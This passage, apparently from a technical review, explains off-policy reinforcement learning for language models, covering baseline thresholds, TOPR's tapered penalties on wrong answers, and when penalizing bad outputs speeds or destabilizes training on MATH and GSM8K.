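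With penalties alone, off-policy training can even reinforce an error. Suppose instead that only A is right and the current policy already gives B a probability of 0.95. The penalties on B hardly lower its score, because their effect on it is proportional to 1 − 0.95. The penalties on C raise B's score by more than that, so B becomes more likely.

Arnal and colleagues also study repeated training, where the trained policy replaces μ after each round. They prove that the average reward never falls from one round to the next as long as V stays below V^μ. It reaches the best possible value only if V is low enough that the best output survives the first round. A very low baseline meets both conditions but slows training.

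A simulated choice among 100 options with random rewards between 0 and 1 illustrates this. The average reward under μ was about 0.54. When the baseline V crossed that value, the policy collapsed onto one option that wasn't the best and didn't recover in 40 rounds of training. Baselines of 0.525 and 0.54, just under the threshold, also led to lower final rewards than baselines of 0.5 or less.

### The baseline test on language models

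Arnal and colleagues then trained two Llama models and a Qwen model on the MATH problems, with rewards of +1 and −1. The generating model wrote eight answers to each question, and the trainer updated it only once every 250 steps. Because the average reward differs between questions, they set each question's baseline to the average of its eight rewards plus a shift δV. This puts the theorem's threshold at δV = 0 for every question.

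In a comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all seven runs with a shift of zero collapsed, while training with a shift of −0.1 was more stable. Runs with larger shifts collapsed sooner. Among negative shifts, accuracy on the training problems tended to improve as the shift approached zero, and test accuracy did too, though less strongly. Arnal and colleagues therefore suggest a shift of about −0.1. Training with this shift was also faster and reached higher accuracy than GRPO in the same off-policy conditions, although they say the comparison needs more testing.

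The recommended shift of −0.1 is small. When a model gets between a quarter and three quarters of its answers to a question right, the shift gives an effective ratio of about 1.2 to 1.3, which is within KTO's interval of 1 to 3/2. When all eight answers are wrong, the shift gives each a weight of +0.1, so the trainer slightly rewards them.

This odd reward is useful because it helps keep the model close to its older version. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline is the same as adding a term that makes the model imitate that version's answers. Lowering it slightly seems to have been enough to prevent collapse in these runs.

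*ASymPO* (2026) argues that weights that sum to zero across the answers to a question don't guarantee a balanced loss, because each weight multiplies a log-probability under the current model, and these log-probabilities can become unequal when the data are old. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interprets the lowered baseline as pessimism about outputs that the data cover poorly, but its analysis also requires a KL term, which Arnal and colleagues left out of their main method. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives Arnal and colleagues' recommended shift as 0.01. Under that paper's formula, a positive shift would strengthen the penalties, so anyone copying the setting should check its sign.

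The theorem also guarantees less for language models than it seems to. Below the threshold the probabilities settle, but the proof shows that the scores behind them can keep growing without limit. This is harmless when each output has its own score, but in a language model the parameters that produce those scores also determine every other answer, so the growth could change those answers too.

### Weaker penalties on outputs the model no longer produces

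A baseline changes the weight of every penalty on a question equally, including those on errors the model still makes. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, instead adjust each penalty to the current model. Their method, TOPR, gives every right answer its full weight and multiplies the penalty on a wrong answer by

min( π(y) / μ(y), 1 )

This weight is 1 when training begins and falls as the answer becomes less likely. At a log-ratio of −5 it is 0.007, compared with 0.76 for NPO with β at 0.1. The data contain each answer in proportion to μ(y), so multiplying by π(y)/μ(y) makes the answer's average penalty proportional to how often the current model would produce it. TOPR therefore approximates penalizing the current model's errors without generating new answers. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the resulting objective has an upper limit, which it wouldn't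 have if the penalties kept any minimum weight above zero.

One test of TOPR trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model wrote 16 solutions to each of the 7,473 training questions and was then trained on them in a single pass, without a KL penalty. When the penalties were not weakened, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and by the end most solutions had no readable answer. PPO stopped improving early because its clipping removes the gradient from examples whose probabilities have changed substantially. DPO did better than both, and TOPR did best.

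The collapse also shows the limits of Arnal and colleagues' threshold. Only about a third of the solutions in this default setting were wrong, so with rewards of +1 and −1 the average reward was about 0.33. The baseline of zero was therefore below the overall threshold, but it was above the threshold on questions the model mostly got wrong. Penalties on those questions may have caused the damage, as may the unlimited growth of the scores.

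Training on right answers alone was stable but ended with substantially lower accuracy than TOPR, which also penalizes wrong answers but reduces the penalty as the model becomes less likely to produce them. Including wrong answers helped most on questions for which the model had found few or no right solutions. On MATH, TOPR nearly doubled the model's original accuracy.

### How many approved examples TOPR needs

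Le Roux and colleagues built two training sets of 50,000 solutions, one with 10 percent right answers and the other with 50 percent. They then used a baseline c to vary the effective share of right answers from 1 to 100 percent:

effective share = p(1 − c) / (1 + (1 − 2p)c)

where p is the actual share. For example, a baseline of 0.8 turns an actual share of 50 percent into an effective share of 10 percent, because each wrong answer then has nine times the weight of a right one.

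With every set, accuracy was highest at an effective share of about 10 to 20 percent. It fell at very low shares and dropped markedly above 50 percent. The best range for MATH was about the same. In KTO's terms, this range is an effective ratio of 0.11 to 0.25, whereas Arnal and colleagues' model collapsed at a ratio of 1.

The two results probably differ because only TOPR's penalties shrink during training. TOPR's effective share of right answers, 10 to 20 percent, counts every wrong answer at its starting weight, but many of those penalties fall almost to zero. Right answers should therefore make up a larger share of the actual updates by the end. Using a 10 to 20 percent share with penalties of constant strength would probably ruin the model.

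Le Roux and colleagues suggest that the mix of questions may also explain part of the result. Right answers come mostly from easy questions, so giving them less weight shifts training towards hard ones. The best share may therefore partly reflect which questions the model practises.

Choosing the examples worked slightly but consistently better than reweighting them. Le Roux and colleagues then sampled 64 solutions per problem, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the training set with randomly chosen incorrect ones. Over several rounds on GSM8K, this method reached 79.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for uniform sampling. It helped less in the early rounds on MATH, when the model produced few extra correct solutions.

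Keeping the full weight on right answers also mattered. Le Roux and colleagues tested a variant that multiplied this weight by the same capped ratio. When right answers were scarce, the penalties made them less likely too, and the rewards for right answers then became too weak to bring them back. TOPR recovered in these cases.

The cap of 1 protects against the opposite problem, a wrong answer that has become more likely since the older model wrote it. Le Roux and colleagues removed the cap and loosened the usual limit on the size of each update, using a training set with 60 percent wrong answers. The share of the model's solutions that were unusable rose from 12 percent before training to 31 percent by the end. TOPR still improved the model under the same conditions.

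*Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) uses penalties that depend on how unlikely the current model has become to produce an output. It compares them with AsymRE and with a single reduced weight for all penalties. According to the paper, the latter two are closely related when rewards are binary.

### When pushing down bad outputs speeds learning

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) make a more favourable case for penalties. They compared supervised, contrastive and reinforcement-learning methods on small illustrative problems and on full-scale language models. They describe both penalties and on-policy sampling as mode-seeking, meaning that they concentrate probability on some of the good outputs instead of spreading it over all of them. According to Mu and colleagues' summary of the claim, penalizing bad outputs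 concentrates probability on a subset of high-reward outputs faster than supervised training on good outputs does.

The three-output example shows how this could be true. If A is the right answer, three approvals of A raise its probability from 0.60 to 0.85. Three penalties on C raise it to 0.89, because repeated penalties on C grow stronger while repeated rewards for A grow weaker. But if B is the right answer, the same three penalties cut its probability from 0.30 to 0.11. The squeezing effect and the faster learning both come from probability moving towards outputs the model already favours, so penalties on rare outputs help only if the favoured outputs are good.

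Penalties are safer when the trainer uses fresh samples from the current model. This holds even when the model's most likely answer is wrong, because the trainer then samples and penalizes that answer often, as in Zhu and colleagues' mathematics experiments. Ren and Sutherland similarly explain that, in DPO, answers sampled from the model are less likely to be in the low-probability regions where penalties do the most damage.

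However, a model's samples soon become outdated during training. In Le Roux and colleagues' experiment, all the solutions came from the model before training. Full-strength penalties on them helped at first but became destructive within a single pass through the data, as the model moved away from its starting version. The claim that penalties speed learning therefore holds best for the model's own recent samples. For older samples, it seems to depend on penalties that weaken as the model changes.
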